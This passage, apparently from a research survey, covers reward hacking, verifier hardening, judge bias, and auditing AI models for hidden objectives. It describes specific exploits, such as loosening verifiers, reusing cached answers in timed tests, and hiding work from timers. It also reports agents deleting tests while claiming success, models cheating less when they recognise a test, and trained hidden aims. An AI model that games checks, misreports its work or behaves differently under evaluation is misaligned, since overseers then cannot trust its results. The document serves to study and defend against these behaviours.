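where $\lVert R \rVert_2$ is the overall size of the true reward. In the example with the faulty state, $K$ is at least 50,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the distance gets multiplied by 80 million, so even a tiny one rules out almost nothing. There is also a circularity, since a designer can't know what the trained policy will do without training it. The practical advice is to use data that covers as much plausible behaviour as possible.

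A designer can do without data if the proxy is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ on any possible step, because then no policy's return is off by more than $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the regret is at most twice that. This condition is demanding, since an error of 0.02 per step, as in DoorKey, allows a loss of up to 4 when the goal is worth only 1. The STARC bound also covers all policies, but it requires a trusted reward and an environment small enough for an exact calculation.

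Reward models for language models have the same problem. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better results, but that models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different amounts of regret. One likely reason, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that developers usually measure accuracy on a fixed set of answers, which may be very different from the ones the learner produces during training.

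### One reward, checked in full

The reward below is made up, but its faults resemble mistakes that models made in the humanoid package task. The instruction is to push a box to a target while keeping both hands on it.

```python
def reward(s):
    lean = -0.1 * s.torso_tilt
    near = 0.5 * (1 - s.box_to_target / 3)
    hands = 0.2 if s.hands_to_box < 0.1 else 0
    arrived = 8 if s.box_to_target < 0.1 else 0
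    return lean + near + hands + arrived
```

The documentation gives distances in metres and `torso_tilt` in degrees. The box starts 3 metres from the target, and the episode ends when the box comes within 10 centimetres of it or after 500 steps. The discount factor is 0.98.

Checking the units reveals the first fault. A robot that leans forward by 10 degrees to push loses 1 point per step, which is more than the `near` and `hands` terms can add together. The author model probably wrote the penalty for radians, which would make it about 0.02. Ranking recorded behaviour would also reveal the fault, even using CARD's averages, because a robot that pushed the box would score lower than one that walked away upright.

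We can find the second fault by adding up the per-step terms. The robot gets 0.675 per step for holding the box 15 centimetres short of the target. Over the rest of a long episode, this adds up to about 34, while finishing is worth 8. The obvious repair is to raise the reward for arriving to 50.

The next table gives the discounted total for several behaviours before and after that repair, assuming that the first fault has been fixed and the penalty for leaning is negligible. The push moves the box 3 centimetres per step.

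| Behaviour | Designer's ranking | Total, 8 for arriving | Total, 50 for arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the box to the target | 1 | 16.9 | 22.8 |
| Stops 15 cm short and holds the box there | 2 | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| Holds the box without moving it | 3 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Walks away | 4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Before the repair, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is 0.67 because stopping short scores higher than finishing. CARD's test would not have detected this, since the reward per step is about 0.17 for the push and only 0.04 for stopping short. After the repair, the coefficient is 1, the highest possible value.

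Suppose the robot holds the box for 20 steps and then throws it, and the box reaches the target 20 steps later. The throw scores 9.6 under the original reward, well below the push, but 28.3 under the repaired one, higher than anything in the table. The larger reward for arriving made it worth getting the box there sooner, and the robot loses only 0.2 per step by letting go.

None of the checks catches this. The units and signs are right, finishing is worth more than stalling, and the program has a term for keeping hands on the box. The ranking is perfect because no one recorded a throw. Measuring the distance from the benchmark's own success test wouldn't help either, since Lee and colleagues found that a thrown box passes it. One recording of a throw would expose the fault, but someone would first have to think of throwing the box.

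## Does attacking an objective find flaws that reading it misses?

In an adversarial audit, a capable model looks for tricks like the thrown box before the real training starts. The designer tells it to earn the reward without doing the task. If it succeeds, a person or another model repairs the objective, and the attack starts again on the repaired version. RubricArmor does this for rubrics, but most of the evidence comes from tests for computer tasks.

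### An audit of 1,860 tasks

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,860 tasks in which an AI agent works at a computer's command line. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 tried to pass each task's verifier by a shortcut, without seeing the verifier's code. At least one model succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, at least one succeeded on 47 of 89 tasks.

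A model told to cheat sometimes solves the task legitimately, so a judge model separated hacks from legitimate solutions. It classed 75% of the 4,848 passing attempts as hacks. People checked the first 49 tasks with a reported hack and found no false positives.

The 22% is uncertain because the count of hackable tasks varies between papers. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) had earlier reported the same number of successful attacks, 3,632, but counted 323 hackable tasks out of 1,968 (16%), with only 13 in Terminal Bench 2.0. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counted 331. The attacks are the same, so the difference seems to come from how the researchers counted tasks.

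Many of the shortcuts worked because the verifier checked something easier than the task. One verifier looked for a required setting in a configuration file and accepted it inside a comment, where it has no effect. More than half of the hackable tasks came from SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks. People wrote most of the other verifiers, so human-written verifiers could be exploited too.

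### Attack, repair and check

Zeng and colleagues then built a system that repairs such tasks automatically. It first moves the verifier into a fresh copy of the environment, because an agent can alter the tools that the verifier relies on if the verifier runs where the agent has been working. The system copies over only the files on a list. To draw up the first list, it runs a known solution and records which files the solution changes.

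Next, a model acting as the hacker reads the verifier's code and gets three attempts to earn the reward without doing the task. If a judge confirms a hack, a model acting as the fixer changes the verifier, the environment or the list of files. The hacker then attacks the new version. This continues for up to 15 rounds.

A verifier that rejected everything would stop every attack, so each repair has to pass three tests:

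- A reviewing model blocks repairs that weaken or hide a check, or that change what counts as finishing the task.
- The system replays known legitimate solutions, and all of them must still pass.
- A model that sees only the original instructions has to solve the task from scratch.

On one task, a repair passed all 11 replays but omitted from the list a file that a new, legitimate solution needed. The fresh attempt failed, which exposed the mistake. Claude Opus 5 solved the final tasks honestly in 91.2% of attempts with all three tests in place, and in 71.2% when the researchers removed them.

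### Before and after

GPT-5.6-Luna attacked and repaired the verifiers for Terminal Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6-Terra did the same for KernelBench, where agents write faster programs for graphics chips. Three stronger models then attacked the repaired verifiers. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, first for attackers that couldn't see the verifier and then for attackers that could read its code.

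| Tasks | Attacker | Hidden, before | Hidden, after | Readable, before | Readable, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench (102) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 43.5 | 7.8 | 82.4 | 49.3 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 99.3 | 63.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2 | 8.2 | 83.3 | 40.2 |
| SETA (155) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 69.0 | 20.2 | 80.6 | 66.2 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 90.1 | 35.1 | 98.9 | 74.2 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.2 | 27.5 | 92.9 | 71.8 |
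| KernelBench (53) | GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 62.9 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 93.1 | 0.0 | 98.1 | 81.1 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.9 | 1.9 | 64.2 | 44.0 |

The repairs cost about $1.50 to $4.40 per task in model use. Honest success fell by no more than two percentage points on Terminal Bench, but by four to eight on SETA.

Most of the protection against known exploits came from separation. When Opus 5 was given a list of publicly documented exploits for Terminal Bench, it succeeded in 95.4% of attempts on the original tasks, 18.3% after separation alone and 5.2% after the repairs. When the attacker could read the verifier, separation lowered its success rate only from 99.3% to 96.1%, and the rounds of attack and repair then lowered it to 63.1%.

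The higher figures are worth taking seriously as a warning, even though the lower ones seem more relevant because a learner usually can't read its verifier. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the program-writing system AlphaEvolve, recommends keeping the scoring logic in a separate file that the model can't see. But secrecy protects less in training than in a few isolated attempts, because a learner may try a task thousands of times.

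### Three failed attacks are weak evidence

One KernelBench task was to speed up a program that averages a large table of numbers. After three other attacks and repairs, the hacker submitted a program that gave correct answers during the verifier's correctness check but worthless ones during its speed test. The fixer made the verifier check every timed answer. Every timed run still used the same input, so the hacker's next program computed the answer once and reused it. The fixer then varied the inputs. After the hacker's next three attempts failed, the system labelled the task robust. Opus 5 later found another exploit, which moved the work to a part of the computer that the timer didn't measure.

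Opus 5 could exploit 295 of the original tasks without seeing the verifier. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them, the study's summary figure. Some of the 201 probably still have exploits that Opus 5 would find with more attempts, because an attack that works one time in five will fail three times in a row about half the time.

### What reading adds, and what both can miss

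Attackers do much better when they can read the verifier. In Zhong and colleagues' earlier experiments, the score on a KernelBench task was the reference program's running time divided by the submission's. On two occasions, attackers that could read the verifier raised the score by slowing down the reference program. Attackers that couldn't read the verifier never did this in 49 attempts.

Attacking an objective also shows which of the flaws found by reading matter. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that reads a benchmark's code using a list of eight common kinds of flaw and then has to build a working exploit. It reported 219 flaws in ten benchmarks, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a single task. Many of the flaws affected only one task, but one flaw in the shared grading system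 could make a whole benchmark exploitable.

One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits. But when BenchJack attacked again, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Those four already had better designs, such as strong separation between agent and grader, and further rounds brought the success rate on them below 10%. Where the agent and the grader shared a process, patches were easy to get around.

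Attacks miss some flaws. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* took correct outputs for 40 scientific tasks, corrupted them by scaling, shuffling or blanking out values, and ran each task's verifier on the results. Five verifiers accepted clearly wrong answers. One of them checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when all the locations were missing. The study's attacks had exploited none of the five. An attacker looks for a way to avoid the work, whereas corrupting a correct answer shows how wrong an answer can be and still pass. Corruption also requires no AI model, only a correct answer to start from.

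### Can weaker models prepare objectives for stronger learners?

Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that weaker hackers can help find flaws. The weaker hacker makes up for some of its disadvantage by reading the verifier. When it couldn't, Opus 5 succeeded in 25.8% of hidden attacks on the finished Terminal Bench tasks, compared with 12.1% when it could. More rounds also helped, though with diminishing returns. Opus 5's success rate when it could read the verifier fell by 19 points in the first two rounds and by 14 points over the next 13 rounds.

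It is uncertain how far this extends to future learners, because the experiment compared only models that were available at the same time, and a stronger attacker can find many more flaws. In *Auditing Reward Hackability*, Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 22.4% of 49 programming tasks, while the newer Sonnet 5.5 found them in 57.8% of the same tasks. Sonnet 4's failure to find an exploit would therefore have been poor evidence that Sonnet 5.5 would find none.

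The study also kept only tasks that the weaker model could solve, because one of the three tests requires a fresh solution. This is a limitation, since a stronger learner needs to train on harder tasks. Zeng and colleagues did not train a learner on the repaired tasks to see whether it hacked less.

GPT-5.6-Sol also decided which attacks counted as hacks, including its own. *Auditing Reward Hackability* shows how unreliable such verdicts can be. One judge reported that new tests had repaired seven of eight hackable tasks, but running the tests confirmed only one. The paper's first version reported a figure higher than 22.4%, but on three tasks the supposed exploit turned out to be the correct fix. Zeng and colleagues attacked the repaired tasks again instead of asking a judge whether the repairs would work, so their results are less exposed to this problem.

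### Catching exploitation as it happens

An audit can also continue into training. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, worked with reward models learned from human preferences. They first trained a hacker to get high scores from the reward model while a second network, the auditor, learned to tell its exploits from good answers. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations as well as benefiting from examples of good answers. The real learner then trains on

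$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \times A^{\gamma}$$

where $R$ is the original reward, $A$ is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ sets how severe the reduction is.

In one test, the reward model scored genuine answers at 0.91 on average and exploits at 0.89, so its score alone could hardly separate them. The auditor gave them average scores of 0.89 and 0.21, respectively. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with average genuine scores would get a reward of about 0.72, and one with average exploit scores would get about 0.04.

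With one learner, Llama-3.1-8B, 56.9% of programming answers gamed the tests after ordinary training, compared with 18.4% after training with the auditor. That was still above the 3.8% rate before this training. Success on hidden tests rose slightly, from 37.1% to 38.4%. The auditor needs examples of the kind of exploit it is meant to detect. Auditors trained on flattery or excessive length did little better than guessing on programming exploits. The method also needs a neural reward model, because it reads internal activations, which reward code and unit tests don't have.

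*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting hacks of programming tests. It gave coding agents 154 hard problems in a workspace where the agents could read and edit the test files.

Held-out tests, which the agents never saw, did not fully separate honest attempts from the rest. Fourteen submissions passed all the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven were hacks, three relied on patterns in the test data, and four were honest attempts with a bug or a slow algorithm. Three other submissions relied on such patterns and still passed every held-out test. A detector for edits to the test files mostly flagged cases where Gemini deleted a file after solving the problem correctly.

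A model judge that read the submitted code did best. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But the comparison of judges included only 12 confirmed cases, and people reviewed few of the submissions that no method had flagged. Contest programs are also short, and Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with judges on larger software projects. Judges may also do worse when they can't see an agent's reasoning. In Bercovich and colleagues' study, the probability that a judge rated a hack as more suspicious than an honest attempt fell from 0.97 to 0.92 when the researchers removed the reasoning.

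The other nine problems had tests that rejected some correct answers. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of these nine, compared with one of the 145 sound problems. Claude Code and Gemini showed the same pattern. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but the result matters because machine-written tests often reject correct solutions. Besides wasting training, such tests can leave cheating as the only way to pass.

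### What the verifier's feedback cannot reveal

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that some information about hacking is missing from the training record altogether. They assume a verifier that accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, the hacks. If $p$ is the share of answers it accepts and $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are hacks, then the share of all answers that are correct is

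$$p\,(1 - q)$$

Suppose the share of answers that the verifier accepts rises from 0.5 to 0.9 during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 0.2 to 0.7. The average reward nearly doubles, but the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 0.40 to 0.27. The verifier's scores measure only the share of answers accepted.

A closer look at the record doesn't help. Imagine two situations with the same learner and verifier, where every accepted answer is correct in the first but some are wrong in the second. The learner gets the same rewards in both, so it makes the same updates and writes the same answers. Any monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both, which makes its detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

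Even when hacks are known to exist, the record doesn't show which answers are hacks. Moya and colleagues also prove that no adjustment based on this record alone can guarantee fewer hacks without reducing correct answers. Swapping the hacks and the correct answers would leave the record unchanged, so an adjustment that suppressed the hacks before the swap would suppress the correct answers after it. The same limit applies to penalties for moving too far from the starting policy.

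The proofs concern methods with no knowledge of the task beyond the training record. A judge that understands the problem can rule out some of the possibilities, and Beigi and colleagues' auditor learned from examples of good answers. Without such knowledge, no analysis of the training record can establish that a verifier is sound.

Audits supply the missing information if they reveal whether some accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues use the audit results to make the audited hacks less likely, but remove any part of that adjustment that would change how fast overall acceptance grows. Under their assumptions, any probability the remaining adjustment takes from hacks goes to correct answers.

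The experiment tested this on a small language model that had to replace digits according to a rule. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a tempting wrong answer with the right ending. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Training with true labels for a quarter of the accepted answers raised this to 95.2%, and using labels for all of them raised it to 97.2%. The theorem requires labels for every hack the learner produces, so the result with a quarter is encouraging, but the task was very simple and the labels were perfect.

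### How many answers does someone need to check?

If someone checks $n$ accepted answers at random, the probability of finding at least one hack is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% or 99% chance.

| Hacks among accepted answers | Checks for 95% | Checks for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 21 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

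Dividing 3 by a flaw's frequency gives roughly the number of random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding it. *Auditing Reward Hackability* examined three public sets of training data, made up of solutions that had passed their tests. Model reviewers judged 6.9%, 5.4% and 2.3% of the sampled solutions to be wrong. At those rates, 42, 54 and 129 random checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong solution.

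These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every hack. A reviewer who misses half of them needs about twice as many checks, or 598 instead of 299 if 1 in 100 answers is a hack. If 300 checks find nothing, the rate of hacks is probably below 1%, but a rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 10,000 hacks among a million accepted answers.

Random checks are a poor way to find an exploit that the model being trained still rarely uses. If the exploit appears in 1 of every 100,000 accepted answers, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it, whereas a model that is trying to cheat might find it in three attempts. If the attacking models miss it too, training can still make it common, so reviewers need to keep sampling new answers throughout training.

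## What if the model that writes the objective has flaws or aims of its own?

Audits that use models to check other models' work will miss whatever all of those models miss. Several studies have measured these shared blind spots and found them to be large. There is less evidence that a model that learned to hack in its own training will write or approve hackable tasks for its successor. The most speculative worry is that a model will write an objective to serve its own aims.

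### Models that make the same mistakes

The clearest measurements come from questions with known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two accurate models agree on most questions anyway. In a set of 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options, pairs chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

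More accurate models shared more of their mistakes. In the smaller set, the researchers' statistical model predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. In the larger set it adds 7, and a shared architecture adds 8. Choosing a judge from another company therefore gives only limited protection against shared mistakes, and the overlap may grow as models improve.

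A judge that shares the learner's mistakes overestimates the learner's accuracy. Suppose a judge marks 100 answers by comparing them with its own. The judge is wrong on 20 questions and the learner on 40, including 15 of the judge's 20. The judge wrongly rejects the 5 answers that only the learner got right. If the two happen to give the same wrong answer on 5 of the 15 questions they both missed, the judge also wrongly accepts 5, so the learner's measured accuracy is 60%, which is correct. If they give the same wrong answer on 9 of the 15, the judge wrongly accepts 9 and the measured accuracy rises to 64%.

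Training on this judge's marks would make those 9 wrong answers more likely. A learner that learned to copy the judge on every question would score 100% but be right 80% of the time.

These figures come from models answering questions, not writing tests, so they don't establish the correlation $\rho$ that determines how much a large set of tests is worth. But they make it unwise to assume that $\rho$ is near zero, even when models from several companies write the tests.

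Rubric judges also make similar errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's high-confidence errors. The study could not separate several possible causes, including that the human raters followed conventions nobody had written down. If so, any judge that read the rubric literally would have made the same errors.

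### Judges that favour their own work

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether judges are more lenient with their own answers. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a unit test. For each judge, they measured how often it passed work that had failed the program's check. They divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for unrelated models' work, so a ratio of 1 means no favouritism. The table gives the coding results for five of the twelve judges.

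| Judge | Correct verdicts | Leniency ratio for its own code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 20.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 1.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 1.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 65% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20.2 looks worse than it is, because GPT-5 made few mistakes overall and a small number of lapses on its own code can produce a large ratio. Its faulty programs may also be harder for anyone to recognise as faulty than a weaker model's, as in Zhang's study of leaky tests. Pombal and colleagues report that favouritism remains after adjusting for each task's difficulty, but on the simpler instruction-following criteria only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1.

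On medical answers, where people had written the criteria and no program could determine whether an answer met them, favouritism shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. But two Llama models were harsher on their own medical answers than on other models'.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, found that every judge ranked its own answers higher than outside judges did. This was true even of Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, which suggests that judges respond to something familiar in the answer itself. Removing the rubric did not weaken the bias.

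If the judge and the learner are related models, then, the learner may start out with higher scores than it deserves, and training will reinforce whatever raises them. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced but didn't eliminate favouritism, with no loss of accuracy. None of these studies had models write the objective. A model also seems likely to write rubrics that miss the faults related models tend to have, but that is an inference from how models answer and judge.

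### How hacking could pass to the next model

Suppose some of a model's training tasks are hackable and it learns to hack them. Its developers then use it to build and check tasks for the next model. The tasks it builds are also checked, and it can hack that check too. In pipelines like DeepSeek's, a task can go forward once the reference solution passes the verifier, so the model can get a task through by loosening the verifier. A successor that trains on loose verifiers also learns to hack, and later builds tasks of its own. Repairing the original tasks doesn't break the cycle, because the model building the new ones has already learned to hack.

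A simple formula shows what the argument depends on. Let $h_n$ be the share of hackable tasks in generation $n$, $b$ the share that ordinary mistakes would produce anyway, and $k$ the strength of inheritance:

$$h_{n+1} = b + k\,h_n$$

If $b$ is 10% and $k$ is 0.5, the share rises from 10% to 15%, then 17.5%, and levels off at 20%. If $k$ is 0.9, it keeps climbing towards 100%. An audit that removes half of the hackable tasks in every generation would hold the share to about 7% when $k$ is 0.5 and 9% when $k$ is 0.9, so even strong inheritance is manageable if the audit keeps working. The audit might stop working if the same model writes and audits the tasks and becomes less strict as the share rises.

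The numbers are invented, and nobody knows $k$. Researchers could measure $k$ by training one model on hackable tasks and another on sound ones, having each write new tasks, and comparing the successors trained on those tasks. Existing evidence covers only some of these steps.

Coding agents sometimes weaken tests and report success. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2%. In one, an agent assigned to update a set of tests deleted one it couldn't get to work, then reported that the work was complete. If those tests had been used as a verifier in training, the deletion would have left a gap for the model being trained to exploit.

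*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that comes closest to showing a flaw being inherited. In the experiment, one agent rewrote another's instructions to improve its performance. The researchers planted tasks involving websites with untrustworthy security certificates, and the first agent added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. A habit in a model's weights is much harder to find than this instruction, which was a line of text that anyone could have read and deleted.

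Hacking can also spread between agents without any training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on more than 20,000 agents, using six frontier models. When the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough and had no teammates' work to look at, 33% cheated. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% did. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as having failed review. The effect carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to look at. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat succeed, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of the others. An author model that reads old tasks and solutions while writing new ones could pick up cheats in the same way, although Vaid's experiments tested agents only on solving problems.

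A model's flaws can also affect its successor through training data. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues found that training on documents that only discuss a model's tendency to hack can make it hack more or less, depending on the documents (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). A successor trained on reports about its predecessor's hacking could therefore hack more or less as a result.

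The value of $k$ could also be small or even negative, because a model that knows many hacks is well equipped to find them in other people's tasks, as models already do when they attack and repair verifiers. Since the same skill helps a model exploit tests and fix them, the argument for inheritance holds only if the model also tends to take shortcuts when its job is to write a sound test.

### What else a model learns when it learns to hack

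An inherited habit would matter more if it brought other bad behaviour with it, and experiments disagree about whether it does.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, researchers first added documents about reward hacks to a model's ordinary training text, at a rate of 1%. These explained tricks such as ending a test program early with a signal that means success. The model then trained on real coding environments where the tricks worked. It learned to use them, and it also began to cooperate with malicious people and, in some tests, to act against human oversight.

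Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 also linked cheating in training to more serious misbehaviour, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's own environments that they knew were hackable. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to get a better score, which it had never done before this training. Its written reasoning often focused on satisfying the grader. But it behaved well when nothing was obviously scoring it, and the researchers found no sign that it pursued reward beyond the task.

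A third experiment used reinforcement learning alone, with no documents to introduce the hacks. The researchers trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on a varied set of hackable tasks, nearly all in software. Both learned many hacks, and GPT-OSS-120b replaced the program that runs commands with a dummy that always reported success. Both also hacked more on some unfamiliar tasks, but their scores on tests of wider misbehaviour hardly changed. The researchers then tried to provoke wider misbehaviour by telling the model during training that hacking was unacceptable, so that it had to disobey to earn reward. Hacking fell briefly, then recovered, and almost nothing else changed.

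The documents may explain part of the difference. A model trained on documents that describe reward hacking as a single kind of bad conduct might come to treat each successful hack as a sign of what sort of system it is, while a model that discovers hacks one at a time may only learn separate tricks. The third experiment's training may also have been too short or too narrow. The choice of models is probably not the whole explanation, because the same two models become broadly misaligned when trained directly on written examples of bad behaviour. When the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the 2025 result with open models, including GPT-OSS-120b, the models reliably learned to hack but misbehaved more widely only occasionally.

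An author model could pass on hacking even without the wider misbehaviour, as long as its hacking carried over to new tasks that have a score. In both of the 2026 experiments, hacking carried over to such tasks at least some of the time. An author model's work has a score whenever a pipeline accepts some of its tasks and rejects others. The reassuring result therefore does little to rule out inherited hacking, though it counts against the idea that hacking turns models into schemers.

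### How often do the newest models cheat?

If new models hardly ever cheat, the models trained on objectives they write have little cheating to inherit. In December 2026 several news outlets reported that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals. The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December. The test runs each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. The table combines figures from the tracker and from Faisal's report.

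| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With so few scenarios, the results are quite uncertain, and the range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to AI developers.

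There is less evidence comparing models over time than comparing companies, but it also suggests improvement. Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Opus 5. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, as recently as July, all five frontier models that the UK AI Security Institute tested on cybersecurity tasks had cheated. This is consistent with improvement, because a model that cheats in 1% of runs will still be caught if testers run it often enough.

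A more serious doubt is whether models behave the same way outside tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with a tempting shortcut, and it took the shortcut in 34% of runs. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the results as very tentative, and this one comes from a single environment. But if a model cheats less when it recognises a test, it will cheat more often in ordinary work, such as writing a successor's training tasks, than published rates suggest.

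Even if the 1% rate were accurate, it would apply to doing tasks, and the rate for writing them could be higher or lower. In the formula, better-behaved models reduce what one generation adds to the next, but they don't change $b$, the share of tasks that are hackable by mistake.

### Could anyone detect an author with a hidden aim?

A model with an aim of its own could write an objective that trains another model to serve that aim. The studies of reward code, rubrics and tests found many errors and no sign of a motive behind them, but none looked for one. Anthropic's reward-seeking model isn't an example either, because a model that seeks only a high score on its current task has no reason to shape its successor and would write whatever objective the pipeline accepts.

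Reading the objective would expose only a clumsy attempt to bias it. If a model that favoured chocolate wrote a criterion giving a point for adding chocolate to any recipe, a reader would notice. If the model instead left out the criterion that penalises unsuitable ingredients, nobody could tell from the objective whether the omission was deliberate. Honest authors often leave things out too, so the designer would also have to investigate the model.

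In 2025, Anthropic tested whether such an investigation can succeed. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to aim for high ratings from reward models, even by doing things users wouldn't want. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. Then they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors. The model also exploited the other five and new ones described in a prompt, so it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it not to reveal that aim.

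Four teams then examined the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three with full access to the model and its training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read the replies, did not. The successful teams found the small group of documents about reward models' errors, some by examining the model's internal activations and some by getting it to reveal what it had learned. The fastest team used activations, but a simpler search of the training data by meaning would also have worked.

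The developer of an author model is in much the same position as the three successful teams, while a designer who uses the model through a company's online service is in the position of the fourth. Four teams and one model are limited evidence for this comparison, and the exercise was unrealistic. Training the model to hide its aim made the aim harder to find, but the aim depended on facts stated outright in a few documents, which made it easier. An aim that formed gradually over millions of training tasks would leave no such documents to find. Ordinary behavioural tests may not help much, because Anthropic's researchers found it very hard to tell from them that their reward-seeking model was misaligned.

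Unlike these teams, auditors of an author model have a large body of objectives that the model has written, so they could check whether its errors favor the same thing across many unrelated tasks. If its objectives for recipes, menus and shopping lists are all too lenient about chocolate, chance is a poor explanation. A blind spot shared across those tasks could also produce this pattern, so it would justify investigating the model but wouldn't prove that the model has a motive.

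## What can a designer do when no audit is complete?

A designer can read an objective line by line, try to exploit it and check a sample of the results, and still miss a flaw before training on it. Several methods limit the damage from a missed flaw. The learner can treat the written reward as uncertain or stay close to behaviour that people already trust. The designer can also require several rewards to agree, or have people judge the results between rounds of training. Each method has a drawback, usually lower performance.

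### Reading a reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Its designer tests it on dirt and grass, but it later encounters lava. The reward has no penalty for lava because the designer never thought of it, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives straight across.

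Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour there. If $\tilde w$ is the written reward, $\tilde M$ the training environment and $w$ a candidate for the true reward, then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

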